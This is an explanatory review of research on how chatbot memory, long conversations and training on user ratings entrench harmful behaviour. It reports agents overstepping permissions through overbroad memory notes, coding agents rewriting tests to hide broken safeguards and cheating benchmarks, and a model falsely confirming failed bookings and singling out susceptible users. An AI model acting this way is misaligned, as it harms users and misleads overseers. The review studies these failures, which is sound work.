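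A language model rated the scope of 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. It judged 93% of the notes to be broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Some of these judgements are debatable, since "you don't need to keep asking me" could well express a lasting preference. But hardly anyone who says it about a to-do file would also want the chatbot to make a $1.2 million payment without asking.

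Notes with narrower wording were only slightly safer. Those at the lower levels of the scale led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, compared with 69 to 94% for the Claude models, but its unsafe actions still increased in every comparison. A product that checked only the text of its notes would therefore miss much of the risk.

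An agent can also overgeneralize from a user's personality. Zhang and colleagues used 105 test cases to examine whether traits such as impatience affected an agent's settings for approval, logging or undoing changes. For Sonnet 4.6, their judge found a failure in 23% of cases without memory and in 77 to 91% with it.

### Kindness and strictness as lasting rules

A request for a certain kind of feedback can spread in the same way. Liang and colleagues wrote messages in the voice of users who had suffered a loss, wanted kindness instead of advice, and mentioned a hobby where criticism would hurt. Agents turned these into "empathy notes". Other messages were from users harmed by careless praise, such as a student who failed an exam after months of hearing that everything was fine. Agents turned these into "rigor notes".

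With empathy notes, Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%. When the user had written the weaker of two poems, it chose the user's poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. The mathematical result is better evidence of harm, because the quality of a poem is partly a matter of taste and some people would forgive a friend for favouring their poem.

Rigor notes had a larger effect in the other direction. Without memory, the Claude models found flaws in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. With rigor notes, the share rose to 60.5% for Opus 4.7 and 64.5% for Sonnet 5. It also rose to 53.9% for Fable 5, even though permission notes had barely changed that model's behaviour, so resistance to one kind of memory may not extend to another.

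Coding agents that had spent ten sessions correcting outdated tests learned to change a test whenever it failed. They then rewrote correct tests that had caught broken safeguards. Sonnet 4.6 hid a broken safeguard this way in 78% of cases, up from 11%. Notes from the same sessions also raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on an existing coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's rate barely changed.

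### What happens as memories accumulate

A single note can do damage, and products keep memories for months. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), tested whether the danger grows as more memories are stored. Counting failures over time would not show this. When they ran an email assistant on an Enron employee's mailbox from the period before the company collapsed, violations accumulated with and without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

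The researchers therefore kept the test fixed and varied only the memory. An AI office assistant worked through about 4,000 simulated messages at a medical practice or a university registrar's office. After every 200 messages, they froze its memory and gave it the same 40 harmless requests. They counted an answer as a failure only if it was unsafe with the memory but safe without it, and the unsafe part came from something stored.

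Failures generally became more common as memory grew. They reached about 30 to 50% in designs that searched the whole history by meaning, but usually stayed between 10 and 20% in a design that kept only recent messages. Most of the increase remained after the messages were shuffled, so the amount stored mattered more than the order.

These rates are upper bounds. The researchers drew their stress-test requests from cases that had already made at least one memory design fail, and randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. Human readers also confirmed only 81 of the 161 failures that the judge attributed to memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors can't create the trend because they don't depend on how much is stored. In some of these errors, however, the judge classified a person's own data as a leak about someone else, and there are more chances for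 that when more is stored.

Most of the failures were leaks and unauthorized promises rather than weakened refusals. For example, an assistant combined two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a summary and then promised £20,000 to a third employee. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse, contrary to what Guo and colleagues suggest about abstract notes. Both findings could be right, because a summary can mix up two people's affairs without making a model more likely to excuse a crime.

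The researchers also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, both of which can use a person's files and command line. The agents had stored a routine that would expose passwords or similar secrets if repeated. With no other memories, none of the agents exposed any secrets. After the researchers added 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless work to their memories, the agents exposed secrets in 10 to 35% of tasks, depending on the model and platform. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so the highest rate represents seven failures.

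### From test cases to everyday use

These experiments compare the same tasks with and without memory, so they are good evidence that memory can cause the failures. They don't show how often this happens in daily life, because every request in PS-Bench is meant to be harmful and every high-stakes task in *The Memory Trap* contains a problem the agent could overlook. Most people rarely make harmful requests, and most payment runs go to the right account.

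The memory systems also differ from those in large products. Liang and colleagues loaded one short note automatically, whereas ChatGPT or Gemini might not select that note from among hundreds. Commercial chatbots may also run requests or answers through separate safety filters, which could catch some of what the model lets through. But real histories are longer and more personal than the invented ones, and could supply more material that seems to justify a request.

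Rates measured on older models are a poor guide to current ones. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were far less affected by permission notes than Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 did respond to rigor notes, and Zhang and colleagues found increases in newer models, so there is little reason to assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

### A writer of dark fiction

Suppose a user spends three months working with a chatbot on a crime novel about a villain who stalks a former partner. The user gets tired of seeing a warning after every violent scene and types, "It's fiction, stop adding warnings." The product saves two notes: "Writes dark crime fiction" and "Doesn't want warnings about dangerous content." Neither the novel nor the notes harm anyone.

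A month later, after a painful break-up, the user asks how someone could follow a woman's car without her noticing, and doesn't mention the novel. A model without memory might refuse or ask what the question is for. A model with the first note may assume that the question is research for the villain. The note makes that explanation more likely, but it doesn't rule out that the user means to follow a real woman, in which case the model's assumption is intent legitimation. If the user is working on the next chapter, the assumption is correct and a refusal would be a nuisance.

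That evening the user, with no ill intent, asks whether it is safe to take sleeping tablets after a bottle of wine. The second note covers this question because its wording includes any dangerous content, but the user had complained only about scenes in a novel. The question is therefore inside sc(m) but outside sc(H). If the chatbot leaves out the warning, the error began when the product wrote the note. If the note had read "For the novel, wants violent scenes without warnings", leaving out the warning would be an error in applying the note.

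No one has tested this case, and PS-Bench has no theme for fiction. A researcher could ask both questions with the notes about crime fiction, with notes about gardening, and with no notes. If the gardening notes weakened the answers just as much, the cause would be personal material in general rather than the link between the novel and the request.

The answer about the car could also become a memory, such as "Researches surveillance for a novel", and make the next request look more legitimate. Guo and colleagues argue that permissive answers can build on one another in this way, which would be a form of entrenchment. However, they tested each request separately, so they did not measure this effect.

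Liang and colleagues propose storing each permission with the task it came from, and training models to treat remembered preferences as evidence instead of instructions when the stakes are high. Such a chatbot would give the warning about tablets and wine regardless of the note. It could also help with the stalking scene by describing the villain's patience and the woman's growing unease, without providing a method that works. The novelist would lose little, and the chatbot would not have to guess whether the user was telling the truth.

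## How repeated conversations can reinforce harmful use

Within a conversation, chatbots readily adopt a user's tone and assumptions and keep to them. It is much less certain that this behaviour changes people and entrenches harmful use. Most of the evidence comes from people who already had a problem, and the few studies that followed users for weeks or months have produced mixed results.

### How a conversation builds on itself

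A false premise can build up over a chat just as the harsher insults did. Suppose a user says that his colleagues are plotting against him and asks which of them is the ringleader. If the model replies by discussing who has been acting strangely, both the question and the reply take the plot for granted, and the most likely continuation is more detail about it. The model would then have to contradict its own earlier text to question the plot.

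Concessions build up in the same way. When a model objects to a request but supplies a small part of it, the partial answer stays in the context window as a precedent. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that three open models gave safe answers less often when a user persisted through a long exchange, and suggested that the models' earlier concessions contributed.

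A new chat breaks the chain, unless the product has saved a note that the user's colleagues are hostile.

### How companion chatbots respond to harmful messages

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of mirroring in companion chatbots in *Illusions of Intimacy*. They collected screenshots that people posted to Reddit forums in 2022 and 2023, and used a vision model to turn more than 30,000 of them into text. The median excerpt was only five turns long.

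An emotion classifier scored each message. The chatbots' replies followed the user's mood far more closely than expected by chance, especially when the mood was joyful or loving. Overall, the chatbots' messages were also more cheerful than the users' and expressed less anger and disgust.

Chu and colleagues then used OpenAI's moderation classifier to check the dialogues for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. About 27% of the dialogues contained a message that scored above 0.5 in at least one category. The researchers call such content extremely harmful, but an ordinary love scene between adults can score above 0.5 for sexual content.

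GPT-4.1 sorted the chatbots' replies to these messages into five types. Chatbots played along with roughly 60 to 70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and they refused or deflected fewer than 10%. When users mentioned self-harm, chatbots politely refused about 12% of the time and gave an incoherent answer or none about 27% of the time. These percentages are rough because GPT-4.1's labels were only 61% accurate when two people checked 100 replies.

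Role-play also calls for playing along. A character who screams at a threat in a horror story has not encouraged violence. But some replies were plainly bad, such as when the chatbot answered "Goodbye" to a user who said they planned to end their life that night.

Chu and colleagues conclude that users start most harmful exchanges, but their counts of when each side first crossed the 0.5 threshold support only a weaker claim.

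| Category | User, first turn | Chatbot, first turn | User, first four turns | Chatbot, first four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 1,268 | 1,262 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,947 | 2,339 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 164 | 70 |

In the first turn, users produced more harmful content than chatbots in every category. Over four turns, chatbots matched users on sexual content and exceeded them on violence and harassment. Screenshots may leave out earlier turns, so the chatbot may have introduced the subject before the first turn shown. Many Replika users complained that Replika did this.

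The study provides good evidence of mirroring but not of amplification. After a user's message crossed the threshold, the chatbot's reply scored higher than the average chatbot reply, but it didn't necessarily go further than the user had. For sexual content, a one-point rise in the user's score was associated with a rise of only about 0.2 points in the chatbot's.

Harmful content became more common during the two years. Sexual and violent language from users increased sharply from early 2023, harassment followed, and the chatbots' use of such language increased in parallel. This pattern would fit entrenchment across a whole community, but the study did not follow individual users. The increase could also be partly due to the large numbers of new people joining the Character.AI forum and to changes in the apps. Forum members also tended to greet shocking replies with jokes and applause, which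 gave people a reason to post more of them.

### An illustration of two-way influence

A harmful pattern can reinforce itself only if the chatbot and the user each respond to the other. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how these responses might combine.

Let u be the user's tendency towards some kind of request and s the system's accommodation of it. Between one session and the next, the user's tendency fades at rate d and rises by a times s. The system's accommodation fades at rate e and rises by b times u:

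u(next) = (1 − d)u + a·s
s(next) = (1 − e)s + b·u

The pattern holds steady when gains match losses on both sides, so that a·s = d·u and b·u = e·s. Multiplying these equations gives ab = de. The pattern grows if ab is greater than de and dies out if ab is smaller.

If a = b = 0.3 and d = 0.2, then ab = 0.09. When the system forgets everything between sessions, e = 1 and de = 0.2, which is greater than ab, so the pattern dies out. When memory keeps most of the accommodation, with e = 0.2, de is 0.04, which is less than ab, so the pattern grows. The table shows the user's tendency when it starts at 1 and the system starts with no accommodation.

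| Sessions later | Chatbot has no influence (a = 0) | System forgets (e = 1) | Memory keeps most (e = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 3.36 |

Even with memory, the tendency dips at first because accommodation takes time to build up, so a study that stopped after five sessions could miss the later growth. A forgetful chatbot slows the decline but does not reverse it.

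The result depends heavily on a, the effect of the chatbot on the person. If a is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the pattern dies out even with memory, because ab falls to 0.03. Experiments on memory and sycophancy have measured something like b and e, but they provide little evidence about a. Real habits also have limits that these equations leave out. The same equations would also describe a harmless interest that grows over time, such as photographing birds.

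### Chat logs from people with delusions

The data that come closest to measuring what this model describes are from people who developed delusions while using chatbots. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people. Most came to the study through journalists or a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model marked 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as seeming to endorse a delusion, meaning a sincere belief in something impossible or highly implausible.

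The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another. In their model, each such message adds to a cumulative influence, which fades with each later message by the speaker it affects. They measured the strength of this influence in log-odds and its persistence by the number of messages it takes to halve.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life in messages |
|---|---|---|
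| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A strength of 1.25 would raise the chance that a typical participant's next message endorses a delusion from about 5% to 15%, before accounting for any fading. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, whose effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. Averaged over the conversations, the largest influence was the chatbot's effect on itself, which is consistent with a model building on its own earlier text.

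A version of the model in which chatbots had no effect on users fitted the data much worse. This shows that delusional messages from the chatbot helped to predict later ones from the user, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages caused the user's. A manic episode or a week without sleep could make a person write more delusional messages and also elicit more of them from the chatbot. The labelling may also add to the apparent influence, because the language model read the three preceding messages before judging each one. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could establish causation, and that deliberately exposing people to delusional replies would be unethical. Because the half-lives are so short, the results are also more informative about single conversations than about habits that grow over months.

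*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined a nearly identical collection of chat logs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the researchers' definition, which includes summarising what the user had just said. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient.

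Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues leave open whether romance kept people talking or whether people who were already absorbed in a conversation were more likely to declare their love.

One participant repeatedly role-played sexual scenarios with the chatbot and asked it for a text that would preserve its personality. The participant pasted this text into new chats and kept revising it. In the illustration, this corresponds to lowering e manually, so the pattern continued without relying on the product's memory.

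The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, and they encouraged or assisted self-harm after 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged those thoughts, 33% and 17%.

These 19 people are not typical users, and most of the identifiable chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. Newer models may behave better. *AI Psychosis* (2026) also suggests that developers can weaken the effect. It tested long conversations between simulated users and three models, including GPT-5, and found that adjusting the replies to the current level of delusion-related language substantially dampened its development. But simulated users can't show how real people would react.

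### Lawsuits over delusions and self-harm

Several people have sued OpenAI over episodes of this kind. Their court filings contain long chat extracts chosen by their lawyers. Everything in the filings remains an allegation unless a court finds it true.

Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he first used ChatGPT in 2023 to request a poem about a pizzeria, and for months he used it only once or twice a month. After moving to GPT-4o in 2024, he wrote several times a week and disclosed his diagnosis. In March 2025 he told the chatbot that he believed he was the "son of man", but worried this was a delusion. It allegedly replied that doubt was "part of the journey". His lawyers also quote later messages in which the chatbot spoke as Jesus and encouraged him to leave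 his life behind.

Lines alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, stored his medical history and beliefs and used them to keep him engaged. Some of the quoted replies refer to earlier conversations, but that doesn't show that memory made the episode worse. By his own account, he had a manic episode on a flight in February, before he told the chatbot who he believed he was. The illness may have driven the conversations, the replies may have prolonged the illness, or both.

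OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing. A spokesperson said the company trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world help, according to a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle as *California Man With Bipolar Disorder Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions*.

The case of another plaintiff, John Jacquez, points more directly to memory. Futurism's *Reality Break* reports that transcripts in his lawsuit show ChatGPT declaring itself a spiritual being named "Amari" within a day of OpenAI's memory upgrade in April 2025. The timing suggests the upgrade may have contributed, but Jacquez says he was already in active psychosis by then, and nobody can tell what ChatGPT would have written to him without it.

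In his lawsuit, Jacob Irwin alleges that his use rose rapidly from 10–15 exchanges a day to more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours, according to Good Morning America. Such an episode can also harm other people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) covers a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions. She alleges that he used it to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients.

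In February 2026 a California Superior Court judge issued an order on coordinating several such cases, including Jacquez's, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order is procedural and doesn't establish any of the allegations.

### Compulsive use

A person can lose control over chatbot use without having delusions. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own use as addictive. It classified 125 as escapist role-play, in which users preferred a fictional world to their own lives, 86 as attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and 13 as endless questioning in search of information.

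Symptoms appeared in 197 of the entries. In 55% of these, chatbots dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour, and in 32%, use interfered with work, school or other parts of life. In 23%, people described failed attempts to cut down, and in 19%, they described distress when they couldn't use the chatbot. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else.

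These accounts are fairly good evidence that some people find chatbots hard to leave, but weaker evidence that use becomes more extreme. Shen and colleagues drew on a standard list of six components of behavioural addiction. The component closest to escalation is tolerance, the need for more and more of an activity to get the same effect, but the symptoms they report do not include it.

The accounts also do not show that the chatbot's adaptation to the user caused the problem. Shen and colleagues instead emphasise that users can get almost exactly what they want, without limit and with little effort. That would be tempting even if the system remembered nothing. Companies can also use ordinary design features to make leaving harder. When users tried to delete their accounts, Character.AI warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving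 Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to goodbyes with guilt or other emotional pressure, and these tactics increased engagement.

Some people recovered by finding something similar to do. Simply trying to stop helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Among the role-players, 18 of the 19 who took up hobbies or other outlets, such as writing stories or role-playing with people, found them helpful. Among people attached to a chatbot companion, all four who tried to build real relationships found that this helped, but none of the three role-players who tried it did. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that people who use chatbots compulsively may need different kinds of help.

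These accounts are forum posts, so they can't show how common the problem is. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) used keywords to estimate that addiction came up in about 1.4% of ChatGPT users' Reddit discussions of sycophancy. This figure doesn't measure the share of ChatGPT users who experience addiction.

### Studies over weeks and months

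Troubled people may seek out chatbots, and random assignment keeps this from skewing a comparison between users and non-users. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned some people to chat with Replika for three weeks and others to play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, they checked who was still using the chatbot or playing the games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a trial of this design with 183 participants and reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

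This trial of 183 people is good evidence that most people who try companion chatbots don't become dependent on them, but weaker evidence about those at greatest risk. It probably included few people who were close to a delusional episode, and people told to chat every day may become less attached than people who seek out a companion. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the groups did different activities rather than using more and less adaptive versions of the same chatbot.

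*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to account for the link. The result was similar when the researchers excluded people who had stopped using chatbots.

The direction of cause remains uncertain, since people may turn to a chatbot because their friendships are fading. Almost two-thirds of the original participants also didn't return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers. Of the once-active users who did return, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether within roughly a year. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such use usually becomes entrenched.

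### Selection, substitution and benefit

Heavy or disturbing use can increase for reasons other than entrenchment. One possible reason is selection, meaning that people already at risk are more likely to use chatbots heavily. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies. Some role-players in the addiction study had struggled with excessive daydreaming long before they found a chatbot. Chu and colleagues found that companion forums shared more members with mental health forums than with forums about human relationships.

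Another possibility is that someone who spends more time on violent or sexual role-play is spending less on a more damaging outlet, such as harassing real people or a costly pornography habit. The chat log would record only the increase in role-play. One user in the addiction study feared instead that endless customised material would make an existing pornography addiction worse.

People may also use chatbots more because they benefit from them, for example by exploring a frightening or shameful subject safely. One person in the addiction study credited a chatbot with helping them work through trauma and seek medical care. Another used role-play to recreate feelings connected with a traumatic event, as a way of coping.

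Different findings would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Harmful use grows more slowly in people randomly given a less adaptive chatbot |
| Selection | The problem was growing before the person began using the chatbot, and it grows equally with either version |
| Substitution | A more harmful activity declines as chatbot use increases |
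| Benefit | Distress falls as use increases, and falls more than in similar people without the chatbot |

Chat logs alone can't provide most of this evidence. Researchers would need to know what people were like before they started using the chatbot and what they did offline. They could compare a current chatbot with a more cautious one without exposing anyone to replies designed to do harm.

More than one explanation may be true of the same person. A lonely or manic user may be both more likely to start a long conversation and more strongly affected by it (a larger a in the illustration). The average effect across all users could then be close to zero even if a few people were seriously harmed. A trial would need enough vulnerable participants to detect this, and clinicians ready to step in.

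### Evidence on sexual content

The evidence on sexual content is limited. Shen and colleagues found 23 posts about compulsive sexual use, which did not belong mainly to any of their three types. Some users valued the feeling of taking part, which pornography hadn't given them. Others wanted material they were ashamed to look for, or couldn't find, elsewhere.

Two of the accounts resemble entrenchment. One user became frustrated with Character.AI's filter, moved to a service without one and developed a compulsive masturbation habit. This escalation may have come from easier access rather than from a chatbot that had adapted to the user. Another user found it hard to stop, and reinstalled an app in a doctor's waiting room to act out a torture scene, then felt guilty and sick and deleted it.

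The larger studies don't show whether individual users' sexual requests become more extreme over time. Chu and colleagues found more sexual language over time, but in screenshots from different people. In the logs of people with delusions, romance was linked to longer conversations, not to more extreme sexual requests. The finding about word games concerns habit in general.

Researchers could adapt the trial outlined earlier, which turns memory on or off at random, to study sexual requests by consenting adults. They would also need to record whether users were distressed or treated their partners differently, because otherwise they could mistake a change in taste for harm. An adult who keeps returning to the same mild scene, and loses sleep and work over it, may need more help than one whose private fiction becomes darker.

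## How user ratings and conversations change the model itself

Developers train new versions of a chatbot on users' ratings and conversations. Everyone who receives a new version gets the same weights, so other people's habits can shape the chatbot even for someone who turns memory off, starts a new chat every day and has never rated an answer.

### From a thumbs-up to a new version

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of this process. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight of them after the public launch. After the launch, a typical round went as follows:

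1. The product logs conversations and reactions, including thumbs, heart emojis and whether the user writes again within ten minutes.
2. Software removes conversations that fail safety or privacy checks, thins out near-duplicates and caps each character at 3% of the sample.
3. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and Meta trains reward models on their choices. Other models learn to predict how users will react.
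4. Meta trains the chatbot on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.
5. The new version goes through automated tests and then a week-long A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get either the new version or the current one. Each group usually receives about 10% of the traffic.
6. Meta releases the version if it does well, and its conversations supply the next round.

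A thumbs-up needs some processing before a developer can train on it. When an annotator compares two answers, the developer learns which was better, but a user who gives a thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another. Meta therefore trained models to estimate the probability that a given answer in a given conversation would get a thumbs-up. These models can also score answers in conversations that nobody rated, which is how some users' ratings affect the answers others receive.

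This training works better with recent conversations. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from users of either the latest version or earlier versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement than the older ones among people who used the characters.

### Who trains on consumer chats

Providers' rules on training with conversations differ and often depend on the type of account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that ChatGPT trains on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare products.

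According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Google by default also trains on Gemini chats and keeps them for 18 months, and human reviewers can read them. In July 2026, Google said it would also train on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026).

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company uses consumer chats to improve Claude if the user allows it. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules, even if the user has not allowed training. The policy was different in 2024, when, according to ABC News' *One Tech Tip*, Anthropic did not train on chats by default but treated a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to use that response.

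ABC News reported that the training setting for Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was on by default in 2024. Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* compared six assistants, including Grok, in 2026. It found no industry standard and, in some cases, no meaningful way to opt out.

These settings determine whether a company may use a chat, but not how. The company could train the model to imitate the chat, use it as a practice prompt, or treat it as evidence of what users like.

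### How training can enlarge a small bias

A slight preference for agreement in the ratings can have a large effect on the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with a standard idealised description of reinforcement learning:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

Here π_old is the probability that the old model gives answer y to message x, r is the reward model's score, and β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one.

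Suppose a user states a false belief and the old model agrees in 20% of its answers. The reward model gives every answer that agrees half a point more than every one that corrects the user. With β = 1, the model will agree 29% of the time after training. With β = 4, it will agree 65% of the time, although the reward model has not changed. A model that began by agreeing in 1% of its answers would reach 7% at β = 4, because it started with few such answers for training to reinforce.

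Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy rises exactly when agreement with false beliefs has a positive covariance with e^(βr) across the old model's answers, after suitable averaging over messages. Here r is an answer's reward score and β is the strength of training. Sycophancy can rise even if agreement doesn't score higher on average, because under strong training a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can be enough. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

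This shows that biased ratings can increase sycophancy, but not that they are its main source. As described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that most of it was present before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* helps explain why studies disagree, because it separates two behaviours in 13 versions of open models. After pre-training alone, every model deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent at that stage, but appeared in every version with later training. That training included example answers as well as preferences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of ratings.

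### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

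An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the ratings signal scores it 1.5 points above. If ratings make up 10% of the total weight, the frank answer scores 0.75 points higher overall. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores 0.25 points higher. Raising the ratings' weight above 40% therefore favours the flattering answer, even if neither signal changes. OpenAI did not disclose the real weights.

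Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts and a small A/B test. The automated test results were generally good, but none of the automated tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm caused by malicious users, so a chatbot that flattered well-meaning users could pass them.

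Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", though several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and usage. If people reward flattery when their ratings are used for training, they will probably reward it in a test as well, so the test could favour a flattering model.

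By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it began to withdraw the update the next day.

OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. Experiments on stored notes have since found effects ranging from almost none to very large. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from ratings.

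OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and offer more personalization, including a choice of default personalities. These controls could help someone who wants blunt answers, but they could also let someone who enjoys flattery get more of it.

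### Singling out susceptible users

The GPT-4o update was sycophantic enough for people to notice within days. A model that behaved badly with only a few users would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings could produce such a model.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

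When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to use drugs, steal or commit violence. In a trip-booking task, users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed and disliked being told, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, but a small group still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful plans. The text describing this group implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't suggest gullibility, so the chatbot could use other cues to tell the groups apart.

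A made-up example shows why training rewards this. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of answers when the chatbot treats everyone properly. When it exploits them, susceptible users approve 95% of answers and other users approve only 30%.

| Behaviour | Other users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone properly | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Exploits only susceptible users | 60% | 95% | 60.7% |
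| Exploits everyone | 30% | 95% | 31.3% |

The second average is 0.98 × 60 + 0.02 × 95 = 60.7, and the third is 0.98 × 30 + 0.02 × 95 = 31.3. With these rates, exploiting everyone raises average approval only if more than about 46% of users are susceptible. Exploiting only the susceptible users raises it however few there are, provided that the model can identify them.

A company would also have trouble spotting the problem in its averages. An A/B test would need about 77,000 ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 60.7%, and even if it detected the rise, the company would take it for a small improvement.

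Standard tests were not much help in the simulation either. Sycophancy and toxicity scores often barely changed after the harmful training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's.

Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harm but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training generally worked better. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

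The study's main limitation is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. It provides good evidence that models can learn during training to find and exploit any users who reward encouragement to steal or take drugs, but it can't show how many real people would reward it. The models were also fairly small, and companies usually combine ratings with other signals that might penalise such encouragement.

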